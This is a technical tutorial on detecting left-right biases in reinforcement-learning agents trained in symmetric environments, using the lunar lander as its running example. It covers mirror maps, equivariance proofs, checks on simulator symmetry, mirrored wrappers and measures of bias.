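# Detecting left-right biases in reinforcement-learning agents trained in symmetric environments

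## What a directional bias is, and what a symmetric environment guarantees

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to favour one side even when left and right are equivalent in its task. In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) found this bias in a simulated lunar lander, which scored higher and flew a straighter path when it approached its landing pad from the left.

This kind of lopsidedness is a directional bias. To state it precisely, we need some terms from reinforcement learning and an exact definition of a symmetric task.

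### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting scores rather than by copying worked examples. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, and the total reward from one episode is the return. *Basic Usage*, the Farama Foundation's introduction to Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments, illustrates this loop with the lander. One command resets the craft to a starting state, and another, which carries out a single action, is repeated until the episode ends.

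Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* describes the task. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad at the coordinate origin. It earns reward for nearing the pad, slowing down and staying level, plus 10 points for each leg on the ground. It loses 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame a side engine fires. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode with a return of at least 200 counts as a solution.

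The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Usually this is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes the state as input and gives a probability for each action. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards, and the optimal value is the return it could expect under the best possible policy. A training run starts with random weights, puts the agent through many episodes, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, so runs with different seeds can produce different policies.

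### The mirror map and the symmetric environment

Comparing left with right requires a mirror map, a rule that turns each state and action into its reflection. Applying the map twice gives back the original. For the lander, the map reflects across the vertical line through the landing pad.

Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, work out how physical quantities behave under a reflection. A velocity flips only in the component that crosses the mirror line, so horizontal speed changes sign and vertical speed does not. Rotation changes sign as well, because a clockwise spin looks anticlockwise in a mirror. Paired body parts trade places, and quantities such as time stay as they are. Eight numbers make up the lander's state. Here is what the map does to them, and to one action, for a craft that has just touched down on its left leg:

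| Quantity | Original | Mirror image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal position | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Vertical position | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal speed | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vertical speed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Angle | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Angular speed | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Left leg on the ground | yes | no |
| Right leg on the ground | no | yes |
| Action | fire left engine | fire right engine |

Firing the main engine and doing nothing are their own mirror images. In the version of the lander with continuous throttles, an action consists of a main throttle and a side throttle, each between −1 and 1. Mirroring leaves the main throttle unchanged and flips the sign of the side throttle.

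Write $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ for the mirror images of a state $s$ and an action $a$. An environment is symmetric if the mirror map leaves four things unchanged:

- Dynamics: the mirrored action in the mirrored state leads to the mirrored outcome with the same probability, $p(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \bar a) = p(s' \mid s, a)$.
- Reward: $r(\bar s, \bar a) = r(s, a)$.
- Starting states: an episode is as likely to begin in $\bar s$ as in $s$.
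- Endings: an episode ends in $\bar s$ whenever it would end in $s$.

The lander's scoring rules pass. Distance from the pad, speed and tilt have the same size on both sides, and the two side engines burn equally expensive fuel. (Whether the program code matches its description is another matter, and worth checking before anyone blames the agent.)

Much of the literature defines symmetry using only the dynamics and the reward. *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for instance, includes a distribution of starting states in its description of a task, but its definition of symmetry does not constrain that distribution. This is enough for theorems about the best policy, which has to act well from any state, but diagnosing a bias also requires symmetric starting states and episode endings. If the lander's initial push went mostly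 to the right, the agent would get more practice on that side, and a lopsided policy would simply reflect its experience. Similarly, a boundary that is closer on one side cuts episodes short there, which changes how much reward the agent can collect.

### What follows from symmetry

A policy is equivariant if it takes the mirrored action in the mirrored state. For a policy that chooses at random, the probabilities must match: $\pi(\bar a \mid \bar s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. This condition only relates pairs of mirrored states, so an equivariant policy can still produce lopsided movement. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot that climbs onto a tall box. The climb needs uneven leg movements, but symmetry requires only that the robot handle a box behind it the way it handles one in front,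 with the front and back legs swapping roles.

A symmetric environment does not force a policy to be equivariant, but it does guarantee that equivariance need not cost any return. The theory goes back at least to Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*. An appendix to *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2026), a paper on designing circuits for quantum computers, has a short proof, and it begins with values. The optimal value $V^{\star}(s)$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

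$$V^{\star}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\star}(s') \Big].$$

In words, the optimal value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the optimal value of whatever state comes next, where $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts later rewards. By symmetry, replacing every state and action with its mirror image leaves the rewards and probabilities unchanged, and the maximum still runs over all the actions, only in a different order. So the function that gives each state the optimal value of its reflection solves the same equation. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the equation has only one solution, so $V^{\star}(\bar s) = V^{\star}(s)$. A lander to the left of the pad therefore has the same prospects under optimal play as its reflection to the right.

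The same substitution works for individual actions: if $a$ is optimal in $s$, then $\bar a$ is optimal in $\bar s$. Take any optimal policy $\pi$, however lopsided. Its mirror image takes action $a$ in state $s$ as often as $\pi$ takes $\bar a$ in $\bar s$, so the mirror image also uses only optimal actions. Then mix the two evenly:

$$\pi_{\text{sym}}(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(a \mid s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(\bar a \mid \bar s).$$

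Swapping $(s, a)$ with $(\bar s, \bar a)$ only exchanges the two terms, so the mixture is equivariant. It is also optimal, because it never takes a suboptimal action. (The appendix mixes evenly over all the optimal actions, which also works.) The formula averages probabilities. Averaging the throttle settings would be a mistake, because the average of full left and full right is no sideways thrust.

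A time limit complicates this slightly because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. In the appendix, the state therefore includes the number of remaining steps, which the mirror map does not change.

### Where the guarantee stops

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, with an exit at each end. It starts on −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, moves one square at a time, and loses a point per step. From −1 and 1, the best move is towards the near exit. On square 0, a neutral state (one that is its own mirror image), left and right are equally good. A policy that always goes left from square 0 and otherwise takes the near exit is optimal but not equivariant. No deterministic optimal policy is equivariant here, because the reflection of "left from square 0" is "right from square 0". The only equivariant optimal policy chooses left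 or right with equal probability on square 0. Ties can also occur in non-neutral states, where an optimal policy may not make mirrored choices in mirrored states.

So the common statement that "the optimal policy is equivariant" should say that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, and Bao and colleagues omit this qualifier. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) has the more careful wording "at least one equivariant deterministic optimal policy", but the corridor has no such deterministic policy. Zhen and colleagues also claim only that an equivariant optimal policy exists, and their proof for random policies is valid. For deterministic policies, they select the lowest-ranked optimal action under a fixed ranking and assume that the mirror map preserves the ranking. But the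 map reverses the order of any two actions it swaps, such as left and right.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Suppose the agent in the corridor has no memory and cannot tell which square it is on. If it always steps left, it gets out in 2 steps on average. The only equivariant policy is to step left or right with equal probability every time, which takes 3.3 steps on average. The lander has a milder version of this problem when its optional wind is on, because the eight numbers the agent observes don't include the wind.

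Those two figures are also evidence against the claim in *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2024) that averaging a policy with its transformed copies always improves it. The paper's argument is about distance from the optimal policy and assumes unbiasedness. Averaging "always left" with "always right" gives the coin toss, which is indeed closer to the optimal equivariant policy when the differences in action probabilities are summed over the three inner squares. But the coin toss takes two-thirds longer to leave the corridor than either policy alone. The averaging argument is safe for policies that are optimal in every state, which trained policies seldom are.

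The existence of an equivariant optimal policy also does not mean that training will find it. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared two standard algorithms on a maze with symmetries: DQN, which learns the value of each action and derives a policy from the values, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze. DQN's network developed similar patterns of activity for symmetric states, whereas PPO's network developed similar patterns for states that called for the same action. The same difference appeared in a balancing task with left-right symmetry. An algorithm can therefore master a symmetric task without its network learning to represent the symmetry, although this result concerns internal representations rather than lopsided behaviour.

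### Side preference and competence gap

A directional bias is a systematic departure from equivariance that favours one side. It can be a side preference or a competence gap. An agent has a side preference if it chooses one side more often when both are equally good, like the corridor policy that always breaks the tie to the left. It has a competence gap if it performs worse on one side than in the mirrored task on the other. The policy that steps left everywhere has a competence gap because it needs one step from square −1 but three from square 1.

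Mittal and colleagues saw both a competence gap and a side preference in simulated robots trained with ordinary PPO. The competence gap appeared in cart-pole, a standard task in which the policy moves a cart along a rail to raise a hinged pole and keep it upright. When the pole started flat on the right, the policy moved the cart at once and spun the pole up. When it started flat on the left, the policy first let the pole swing over to the other side, and got a lower return. The side preference appeared in a box-climbing robot, which always led with the same leg. Leading with a favourite leg need not hurt performance, but a preference in one part of a task can create a competence gap in the whole task. The robot had usually learned to climb in one direction only, so when it started out facing the other way, it had to turn on the spot before climbing and turn again on top of the box.

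Unlike a side preference, a competence gap always means that the agent is playing suboptimally. Because the environment is symmetric, the agent could earn the same return on its bad side by mirroring what it already does on its good side.

### A bias that the training data taught

An agent can also favour one side because its training rewarded it for doing so. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. In 2021 researchers trained an agent on the game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, competently avoiding the hazards. When the researchers also placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, the agent failed less often as the share of those levels grew.

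Running right had been correct in every level of the original training. No level started the agent on the right with the coin on the left, so the game was not a symmetric environment, and the agent's habit accurately reflected lopsided data. The habit became a fault only when the conditions changed. The rules of the environment cannot explain a similar bias in a lander trained in a symmetric environment, because they reward left-hand and right-hand approaches equally. That bias must come from the training process or from chance, and the environment has no asymmetry to correct.

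### Why average return can hide a bias

Researchers usually judge an agent by its average return over many test episodes. If half of those episodes come from each side, the average is $(J_L + J_R)/2$, where $J_L$ and $J_R$ are the mean returns on the left and on the right. This average doesn't determine the difference between them. A lander that scores 220 from both sides has the same average as one that scores 290 from the left and 150 from the right. Both clear the 200-point mark overall, but the uneven lander falls 50 points short on average when it comes from the right. The lander that Bewley and Lawry examined was the highest-scoring policy in the public collection they took it from.

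Mittal and colleagues measured this by testing equivalent goals separately, with 500 runs for each, and found differences that can't be seen in the average returns. With ordinary PPO, a robot that pushed a cube to a target had an average return of 16.3, but its returns on equivalent goals differed by as much as 2.3, or 14% of the average. The difference was also about 14% in cart-pole, and it was 3.5% for a robotic hand that turned a cube.

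Splitting the returns by side shows whether an agent performs worse on one side, but not whether it prefers one side, because both choices give the same return. In the corridor, a policy that always goes left from the middle square and a policy that picks a direction there at random both need two steps from the middle and one from either side square. To tell them apart, we have to record which way the agent goes.

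## Checking that the environment really is symmetric

If a lander comes down on the left in most episodes, the cause may be a bias in the agent or an asymmetry in the simulator. The rules of the task treat both sides alike, but the terrain, random noise or physics engine (the library that computes motion and collisions) could still favour one side. The simulator therefore needs to be tested separately, without the agent.

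### Writing the mirror map in code

For the lander, the map takes a few lines of Python:

```python
SIGNS   = np.array([-1, 1, -1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1])
ORDER   = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6]
ACTIONS = [0, 3, 2, 1]

def mirror_state(s):  return SIGNS * s[ORDER]
def mirror_action(a): return ACTIONS[a]
```

The first line holds the sign changes, the second swaps the two leg-contact flags, and the third swaps the side engines, which are actions 1 and 3.

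Applying the map twice must return the original. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a reflection. The check is quick but weak, because any set of sign flips passes, including one that fails to flip the angular speed. A map with the wrong action numbers can also pass. *Performance Analysis of DQN Algorithm on the Lunar Lander task*, by Diddigi, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lists the actions in the order nothing, main engine, left engine, right engine. Someone who numbered that list from 0 would swap actions 2 and 3, which in the simulator are the main engine and the right engine. This swap is wrong, but applying it twice still returns the original action.

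Mirroring can go wrong in more ways with robots. Reversing the sign of an angle works only if zero means upright. If the angle is measured from the horizontal, the mirror image of 80° is 100°. Many walking robots take actions as offsets from a default pose, so if the default knee angles differ between the legs, equal offsets produce unequal knee angles. Sensor signals in world coordinates are also hard to mirror, because the correct sign change depends on which way the robot is facing. A northward velocity is sideways motion for a robot facing east, so it changes sign in the mirror, but it is forward motion for a robot facing north, so it does not. Similar mistakes occur in commercial software. The Unreal Engine bug report *UE-243900* (2025) describes a mirroring tool that turns a working left leg into a right leg that folds backwards.

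### Stepping the simulator from both sides

The next test runs the simulator for one step from a state with some action, and for one step from the mirrored state with the mirrored action. The resulting states should be mirror images, the rewards should be equal, and either both episodes should end or neither should.

The random noise needs mirroring too. At every step, the lander's code draws two random numbers that jitter the thrust, one along the craft's axis and one across it. Only the second should change sign in the mirrored run. Giving both runs the same seed repeats the crosswise jitter and the terrain instead of reflecting them, so even a perfectly symmetric simulator would fail the check.

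Mirroring the eight numbers that the agent observes is not enough to set up the mirrored state, because they leave out the positions and speeds of the legs, which are separate bodies in the simulator. The lander runs on Box2D, a free physics engine for two-dimensional games, which also keeps information of its own. Many solvers of this type start each step from the forces they found in the previous one, a technique known as warm starting. According to the developer's notes on determinism, published by Box2D (2024), the engine has no way to restore this internal state. Norbo, in *[Bepu1Int] Issues with determinsim*, similarly warns that copying the state of the bodies in another engine, Bepu, does not generally reproduce a simulation.

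The clean way to check symmetry is to create two fresh worlds, reflect the terrain and the initial push in one of them, and step both forward, giving the reflected world mirrored actions and noise. Varied or random actions will take the pair through many states.

The left and right sides can't be expected to agree exactly, because computers round their results. In the forum post *Why asymmetric*, jiang reported that a symmetric model of the human body had hip accelerations of −19.2421 on both sides, with a difference of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Over many steps, differences can become much larger. Ros, another forum user, ran a two-legged model with symmetric controls and saw the legs drift apart by up to a few hundredths of a degree in one second. Changing the integrator's accuracy had no effect, and Ros did not find the cause.

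A tester should therefore fix the tolerance in advance, with separate limits for a single step and a whole episode. For one step of the lander in the air, 10⁻⁴ is a reasonable start because it is well above single-precision rounding but small enough to expose a wrong sign in most states. The tester should also check the direction of the errors. If horizontal position is zero at the pad, the positions of the two mirrored craft should add up to zero. A sum that scatters around zero is probably due to rounding, but one that is positive in run after run means the simulator is pushing both craft to the right.

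A failed test does not prove that the environment is asymmetric, because the map may be wrong. The timing of the first mismatch helps identify the cause, since a wrong sign usually shows up within a step or two of free flight, whereas a problem with contacts appears only at touchdown. A robot with a weak left motor is an intermediate case. The simple map fails, but a map that sends a stronger command to the left motor may still produce mirrored movement. Abreu and colleagues call anything that separates the assumed map from the true one a "symmetry perturbation".

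### Comparing the starting states

The step test does not show whether episodes start equally often on both sides. Checking this requires resetting the environment many times and comparing the starting states with their reflections. In a symmetric environment, the share of 10,000 starts in which the lander moves to the right will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. Pushes to the left and right could be equally frequent but differ in strength, so the whole distribution of velocities should also match its reflection. The comparison should include anything the agent cannot observe, such as the terrain.

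### What the lander's code contains

Klimov's *lunar_lander.py* is the source code of version 2 of the lander. For the current version 3, Farama Foundation lists three changes: the wind starts from a new random point in every episode, each reset destroys the old physics world completely, and the declared ranges of the observations are wider. None of these favours a side. *gmgn 0.4.3*, an independent copy of version 3 in the programming language Rust, has the same formulas for terrain, legs and engines as the version 2 code. The parts behave as follows under the mirror map:

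| Part of the code | Symmetric? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hull, legs and joints | Yes | Corners, joint limits and leg motor speeds come in pairs with opposite signs |
| Engines | Yes | The formulas mirror exactly if the crosswise jitter changes sign |
| Rewards | Yes | Only the sizes of distance, speed and tilt count, and both legs earn the same |
| Endings | Yes | The episode ends at the same distance on either side |
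| Initial push | On average | The sideways force is uniform between −1000 and 1000 |
| Terrain | On average | Each landscape is lopsided, but its reflection is equally likely |
| Wind (optional) | Very nearly, on average | Almost every wind pattern has a near-exact opposite |
| Order of calculation | No | The right leg and the leftmost piece of ground come first |
| Rounding | No | Horizontal position counts from the left edge |

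Two of the symmetric entries could be mistaken for asymmetric ones. The code uses the absolute value of `x` to check whether the craft has left the screen, so the check covers both sides, although the documentation gives the condition as "`x` coordinate is greater than 1", which would cover only the right. Farama Foundation also documents a bug that moves the side thrusters when the craft tilts. The shifts are mirrored for left and right tilts, so the bug distorts the physics without favouring a side.

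The code builds the terrain from twelve random heights, with a flat stretch around the pad. It averages each of eleven ground points with its two neighbours. The leftmost point has no left neighbour, so the code looks up item −1 of the list, which in Python means the last item. The terrain stays symmetric despite what looks like a slip, because the rightmost point also uses the last item as its right neighbour. A tester can therefore reflect a landscape by reversing the first eleven heights and leaving the twelfth in place.

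The wind follows a fixed pattern, the sum of two sine waves squeezed into a limited range, and starts at a random point in that pattern. Starting 1,100 steps later shifts one wave by exactly 11 half-cycles and the other by almost exactly 7. An odd number of half-cycles reverses a wave, so the later start gives nearly the same wind in the opposite direction. The same shift also nearly reverses the turbulence, which twists the craft. In version 2, the wind carried on from one episode to the next, so a short series of tests could have had more wind from one side.

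The order of calculation is a real asymmetry. Box2D's *FAQ* explains that the engine solves its constraints (the rules that keep joints together and bodies apart) only approximately, with the Gauss-Seidel method. This method repeatedly corrects the constraints one after another, and each correction disturbs the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order. The developer's notes on determinism confirm that a different order of contacts gives a different result, and that in the latest Box2D this order follows the order in which the program created the objects. The lander's code creates the right leg before the left and the ground from left to right, so a true mirror image would have to create both in the reverse order.

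The effect should be small because the lander's code sets 180 rounds of velocity corrections and 60 of position corrections, whereas games usually use 4 to 8 rounds, according to notes on solvers from Box2D (2024). One exception might be the leg-contact flag, which is worth 10 points. The code clears the flag whenever a leg loses contact with any piece of ground. If a leg leaves one piece and touches the next within a single step, the flag depends on which event the engine handles last.

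Rounding differs between left and right because the lander's world runs from 0 to 20, with the pad at 10. Single-precision numbers are spaced more widely further from zero, so the possible positions around 14 are about a millionth of a unit apart, twice the spacing around 6. These gaps are far too small to matter in one step.

So nothing in the code obviously explains why the lander that Bewley and Lawry found scored higher from the left. Running the mirror test would show the total effect of calculation order and rounding over a full landing.

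(The first leg flag belongs to the right-hand leg, although Diddigi and colleagues label it "Left Leg Contact". The mirror map swaps the flags either way, but the wrong label would reverse a count of which leg lands first.)

### Asymmetries in other simulators

The clearest documented case is in a standard benchmark, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk, described in Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*. In versions 2, 3 and 4, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9. An agent that used its legs differently in the older versions may only have adapted to the right foot's lower friction. The error dates to at least 2018, when version 2 came out, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used this family of environments.

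The fault was in the robot model, not in the physics engine, MuJoCo. MuJoCo treats contact as an optimisation problem with a single best solution, so the order of calculation affects only how close the solver gets to it.

Evidence about PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, is more limited. In the forum post *Need Insight*, a user of Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX, describes a cart-pole whose cart kept drifting to one side, even with friction and damping set to zero. The cause could be the engine, the model or the user's settings.

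Friction can also depend on direction. Many engines approximate the cone that describes the limits of friction with a pyramid, because flat sides are easier to compute. According to the documentation of Genesis, another simulator, this makes friction slightly uneven. A robot facing along one of the pyramid's axes would get the same grip on its left and right, but one facing between the axes could get a better grip when pushing diagonally to one side. A mirror test of a walking robot should therefore include several headings.

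### The mirrored wrapper

Tests of the simulator may miss an asymmetry that matters only in the states a trained agent visits. A mirrored wrapper, which is a layer of code between the policy and the environment, checks for this using the agent itself. It reflects each observation before the policy receives it and each chosen action before the environment carries it out. When the lander is on the right, for example, the policy chooses an action as if the lander were on the left.

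The wrapper reverses any bias in the policy but not in the environment, which it leaves unchanged. In a symmetric environment, a policy that lands on the left 62% of the time would land there 38% of the time when run through the wrapper.

The wrapper has to enclose everything that belongs to the agent, including any rescaling of observations and the rule for breaking ties. Many programs pick the action with the highest estimated value and, in a tie, take the lowest-numbered one. With this rule, the lander always fires the left engine when the two side engines tie. Putting the rule inside the wrapper makes the wrapped agent favor the right engine instead, so the preference correctly counts as part of the policy.

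Now suppose that the lander comes down on the left in 62% of ordinary episodes and in 44% of episodes through the wrapper. The deviations from 50% are +12 and −6 points. If the policy contributes $P$ and the environment $E$, and the two effects add, then

$$P + E = 12, \qquad -P + E = -6.$$

Half the difference gives $P = 9$, and half the sum gives $E = 3$. The policy adds about 9 points to the left, and the environment adds about 3.

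The effects of the policy and the environment need not add. If the policy alone would produce 90% left landings and the environment alone 75%, adding their deviations from 50% would give an impossible 115%. Two conclusions hold even if the effects don't add. In a symmetric environment, episodes with the wrapper are on average exact mirror images of ordinary episodes, so the deviations with and without the wrapper must cancel. These deviations must be equal if the policy is equivariant, because the wrapper then changes nothing. Apart from chance, deviations of +12 and −6 points therefore imply that the policy is not equivariant, and also that the environment is asymmetric or the mirror map is wrong.

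With 400 episodes of each kind, the 95% margin of error on $E$ is about 3.4 points, so an estimate of 3 points could easily arise by chance in a symmetric environment. With 2,000 of each, the margin falls to about 1.5 points.

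## Measuring a suspected bias with mirrored trials

Suppose the lander's environment passes these tests and someone still suspects the agent of favouring the left. The agent might touch down left of the pad more often, score better after drifting in from the left, or fire one side engine more readily than the other. An agent can do any of these without the others, so the tester has to decide what to measure.

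### Outcomes, returns and actions

The simplest measure is the share of episodes that end on each side. It needs only a log of where the craft landed and picks up most side preferences. It does not measure how well the agent lands, and it can miss habits that cancel out. A lander that always goes left after a hard initial push and right after a gentle one might split its landings evenly, although an equivariant policy would have neither habit.

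The return gap is the mean return from a set of starting states minus the mean return from their mirror images. It measures a competence gap but misses side preferences that don't lower the return.

The mirror discrepancy compares the policy's actions. The tester gives the policy a state and its mirror image and checks whether the two actions are also mirror images. For continuous actions, such as throttle settings, the average over $n$ states is

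$$\Delta(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert\, \pi(\bar s_i) - \overline{\pi(s_i)} \,\big\rVert .$$

If the policy gives each action a probability instead, the tester can compare the probabilities:

$$\Delta(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\, \pi(\bar a \mid \bar s_i) - \pi(a \mid s_i) \,\big| .$$

This version runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that in one state the lander fires its left engine with probability 0.5 and its right engine with probability 0.2. In the mirrored state, an equivariant policy would fire the right engine with probability 0.5 and the left with probability 0.2. If the lander's policy instead fires the right with probability 0.3 and the left with probability 0.4, and the probabilities of the other two actions match, the discrepancy for this state is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

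*Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) proposed a squared version of the first formula as a training penalty for simulated walkers. The penalty compares two actions, so it can be computed without any movement, whereas judging the symmetry of a gait takes at least one full stride.

A discrepancy of zero in every state means that the policy is equivariant, so in principle this measure can detect any left-right asymmetry in the policy. But it also counts differences that never affect a landing, and it has no sign, so it cannot show which side the agent favours.

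### A measure with a sign

To get a direction, the tester can average the difference between the probabilities of left and right:

$$B(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, \pi(\text{left} \mid s_i) - \pi(\text{right} \mid s_i) \,\big].$$

The set of states must contain each state and its mirror image equally often. Otherwise, even an equivariant policy could score as biased. For example, if the lander is to the right of the pad in most of the recorded states, an unbiased policy will steer left in most of them.

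With a complete set, an equivariant policy always scores zero. The mirror map swaps left and right, so equivariance means that $\pi(\text{left} \mid \bar s) = \pi(\text{right} \mid s)$ and $\pi(\text{right} \mid \bar s) = \pi(\text{left} \mid s)$. The difference in brackets, $b(s)$, therefore satisfies $b(\bar s) = -b(s)$, and the terms for each state and its mirror image cancel. A neutral state is its own mirror image, so $b(s) = -b(s)$ and hence $b(s) = 0$. The same argument applies to the average side throttle when throttles are continuous.

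A policy can also score zero without being equivariant. The earlier corridor example, where episodes start on square −1, 0 or 1, shows how much the measures can differ. The return gap here is the return from square −1 minus the return from square 1.

| Policy | Exits on the left | Return gap | Mirror discrepancy | Signed measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near exit; coin toss on 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
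| Near exit; always left from 0 | 67% | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Always left | 100% | +2 | 1 | +1 |
| Coin toss on −1; left from 0; right from 1 | 67% | −2 | 0.67 | 0 |

The policy in the last row exits on the left twice as often as on the right, yet it performs worse when it starts on the left, where it moves back and forth between two squares. Its signed measure is zero because the leftward choice on square 0 cancels the rightward choice on square 1, so a tester who relied on that measure alone would miss both effects.

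The sign of the bias also needs careful interpretation with the lander. A side engine both pushes and turns the craft, and the main engine then drives it in whichever direction it tilts. So knowing that the left engine fires more often is not enough to tell which side the craft will land on.

### Behaviour measures and unvisited states

The signed measure is an example of a behaviour measure, a function that gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows a chosen behaviour. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) introduced this definition to explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why agents act as they do. It adapted the definition from evolutionary computation, where researchers use such functions to search for varied solutions. For example, *BXRL* measures tailgating by a self-driving car as the average probability of not slowing down when another vehicle is close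 ahead. Another type of measure subtracts the probability of one action from that of another in the same state. $B$ averages this difference over many states.

Rachum and colleagues recommend calculating behaviour measures from action probabilities on a fixed set of observations. This requires no test episodes, so it is fast and adds no noise from the simulator. It also lets a researcher calculate how each weight in the network affects the behaviour. Their broader formal definition allows any function from policies to numbers, so the share of left landings in a fixed environment also qualifies.

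They also warn that a policy can develop arbitrary habits in situations it never visits, because nothing in training corrects them. Mirroring can create such situations. Suppose a lander always crosses over and makes its final descent on the left. Mirroring its low-altitude states gives low-altitude states on the right, which it never reaches. The network still produces actions for these states, but the actions may be nonsense and could produce a large mirror discrepancy or a signed measure of either sign.

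One way to handle this is to calculate the discrepancy separately for pairs in which the agent visits both states and pairs in which it visits only one. If the second group is large, that may itself indicate a bias, since an equivariant policy in a symmetric environment visits mirrored states equally often. Full episodes avoid the problem because they contain only states that the agent reaches.

### Symmetry of motion and symmetry of task

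With walking robots, a tester could also compare the left and right legs. This measures whether the motion is symmetric, whereas equivariance means that the robot responds to mirrored tasks with mirrored actions. Mittal and colleagues therefore rejected gait measures for their robots and used the return and a squared mirror discrepancy instead. Climbing onto a box unevenly doesn't necessarily indicate a bias, though a limp on flat ground may.

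Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured spatial and temporal symmetry on a simulated humanoid. The spatial score is a mirror discrepancy, and the temporal score compares each joint's action with that of the opposite joint half a stride later. They compared an ordinary policy, one trained with a penalty on the discrepancy, and one whose network is equivariant by construction.

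| Policy | Mirror discrepancy (radians) | Motion asymmetry (radians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.308 | 0.225 |
| Trained with a penalty | 0.082 | 0.166 |
| Equivariant by construction | 0.000 | 0.079 |

The equivariant policy still moved its two sides somewhat differently. Some difference is expected because the test included commands to turn and walk sideways.

The sign matters because small differences between mirrored actions can add up over many steps if they mostly point the same way. The penalised policy's discrepancy was about a quarter of the ordinary policy's, but the robot's paths still tended to bend left when Nie and colleagues told it to walk in eight directions.

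Measures of motion can also have a sign. *Gait Asymmetry from Unilateral Weakness and Improvement With Ankle Assistance* (2026) compares how long each foot stays on the ground. Zero means perfect symmetry, and the sign shows which leg has the longer stance.

### Mirroring as a software test

Nobody knows the ideal landing from every starting state, so a tester cannot compare the agent's landing with a correct answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how two outputs relate. For example, to test a program that calculates factorials, a tester can check that its answer for 11 is 11 times its answer for 10, without knowing either factorial.

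In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) define a metamorphic relation as a rule that two inputs related in a certain way must produce outputs related in a certain way. In a test for directional bias, mirrored starting conditions should produce mirrored episodes. Gross and colleagues stress that satisfying such a relation is necessary for a correct program but not sufficient. For example, a lander that never fires an engine passes the mirror test because it crashes equally badly on both sides.

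Not every violation of symmetry is a fault, since an agent may break a tie to the left without lowering its return. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) devised a test of whether a violation lowers return. They extracted simple rules from trained agents, such as when to avoid an action, and used the symmetries of the task to generate related rules. In driving tasks, for example, they turned a rule about changing to the left lane into one about changing to the right lane. They then forced the agent to obey the new rules. If its return rose, the agent had failed to apply what it learned in one situation to another.

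Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets raised the return significantly, depending on the task. The 5% figure is weak evidence because, at a 5% significance level, a few per cent of useless rules would appear to help by chance. Randomly generated rules also did better than the symmetry-based ones in three of the five driving tasks, so an improvement does not prove that a missing symmetry was the problem. The driving rules also carried over from one nearby vehicle to another, and the results do not isolate the effect of the left-right part.

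A metamorphic test also needs a limit on how far two outputs may differ. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), Valle, Segura and colleagues tested robot controllers that follow written instructions. One of their metamorphic relations was that an irrelevant object placed away from the target should not change the robot's path. With a limit of 0.1 metres between paths, their relations flagged 3,527 cases that an ordinary check of task success had passed, and with a limit of 0.3 metres they flagged 882. The researchers chose the limits from distances observed in a preliminary analysis, so their choice partly determined how many violations they found.

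### Running mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair consists of two test episodes whose starting states and random disturbances are mirror images. Gross and colleagues note that most environments do not let a tester set the starting conditions. For the lander, the tester would have to edit the code to build reflected worlds, as in the earlier simulator test.

A shortcut is to run the agent twice with the same environment seed, once normally and once through the mirrored wrapper, so that both runs have the same terrain, push and noise. In a symmetric environment, the wrapped run is the mirror image of an ordinary run in the reflected world, so a landing on the right in the wrapped run counts as a landing on the left.

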